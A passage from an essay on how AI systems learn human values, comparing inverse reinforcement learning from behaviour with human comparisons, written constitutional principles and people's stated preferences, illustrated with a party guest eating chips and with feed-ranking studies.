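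An advantage of comparisons is that developers can choose the questions. Miriam never gets to show through her behaviour how she feels about being immune, but someone can ask her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people who compare a language model's responses are usually judging how helpful, harmless or truthful a response is, rather than reporting what they want for themselves. On this reading, current training already teaches systems a standard for their role, although its developers describe it as learning preferences.

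Developers can state such a standard directly in written principles. In constitutional AI, a language model criticises and revises its own responses according to a list of principles, and developers then train it on the revisions. A principle can include the reason that de Font-Reaulx finds missing from a reward, for example, that vaccination matters because it prevents illness. But principles conflict, and a short list can't specify how much honesty to give up for a given gain in kindness, which demonstrations often show better.

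A language model's knowledge of norms covers situations that no demonstrator has met. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues thought in 2024 that even strong models struggled with subtle moral questions. Models have improved a lot since then, so this judgement may be out of date. Even with better models, developers still have to decide whose judgements to follow.

Recent work mixes these sources. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) describe the standard training sequence, which uses demonstrations and then comparisons. Wiliński and colleagues (2026) use a reward that combines demonstrations with another language model's quality scores.

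Defenders of IRL can reply that none of this avoids the original problem, because what people say is also behaviour, including Carl's statement that he was on a diet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways of reading an answer, as more behaviour or as a report from someone with special access to her own mind. The second reading makes answers much more informative, but it relies on an assumption about how people's words relate to their wants. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (2018) notes that good measures of people's "true preferences" are hard to define, because those preferences shift with context and over time.

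Milli and colleagues also found a possible drawback to ranking tweets by what users said they wanted to see. Angry and partisan content became less common, but the ranking may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with. Whether that is a failure depends on whether one thinks people ought to see opposing views, which is a different question from what they want to see.

The reply is right that every kind of evidence needs a model of the person, but the models needn't be wrong in the same way. Hunger and habit distort what the party guest eats, while politeness and self-image distort what the guest says about it. If the guest empties the bowl of chips and then asks the host to move it, the two pieces of evidence conflict, and the host learns that at least one is misleading, which counting the chips eaten would not have revealed. Kleinberg and colleagues show that even a small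 amount of this extra data can help a platform find out which of its content is like chips and which is like salad.
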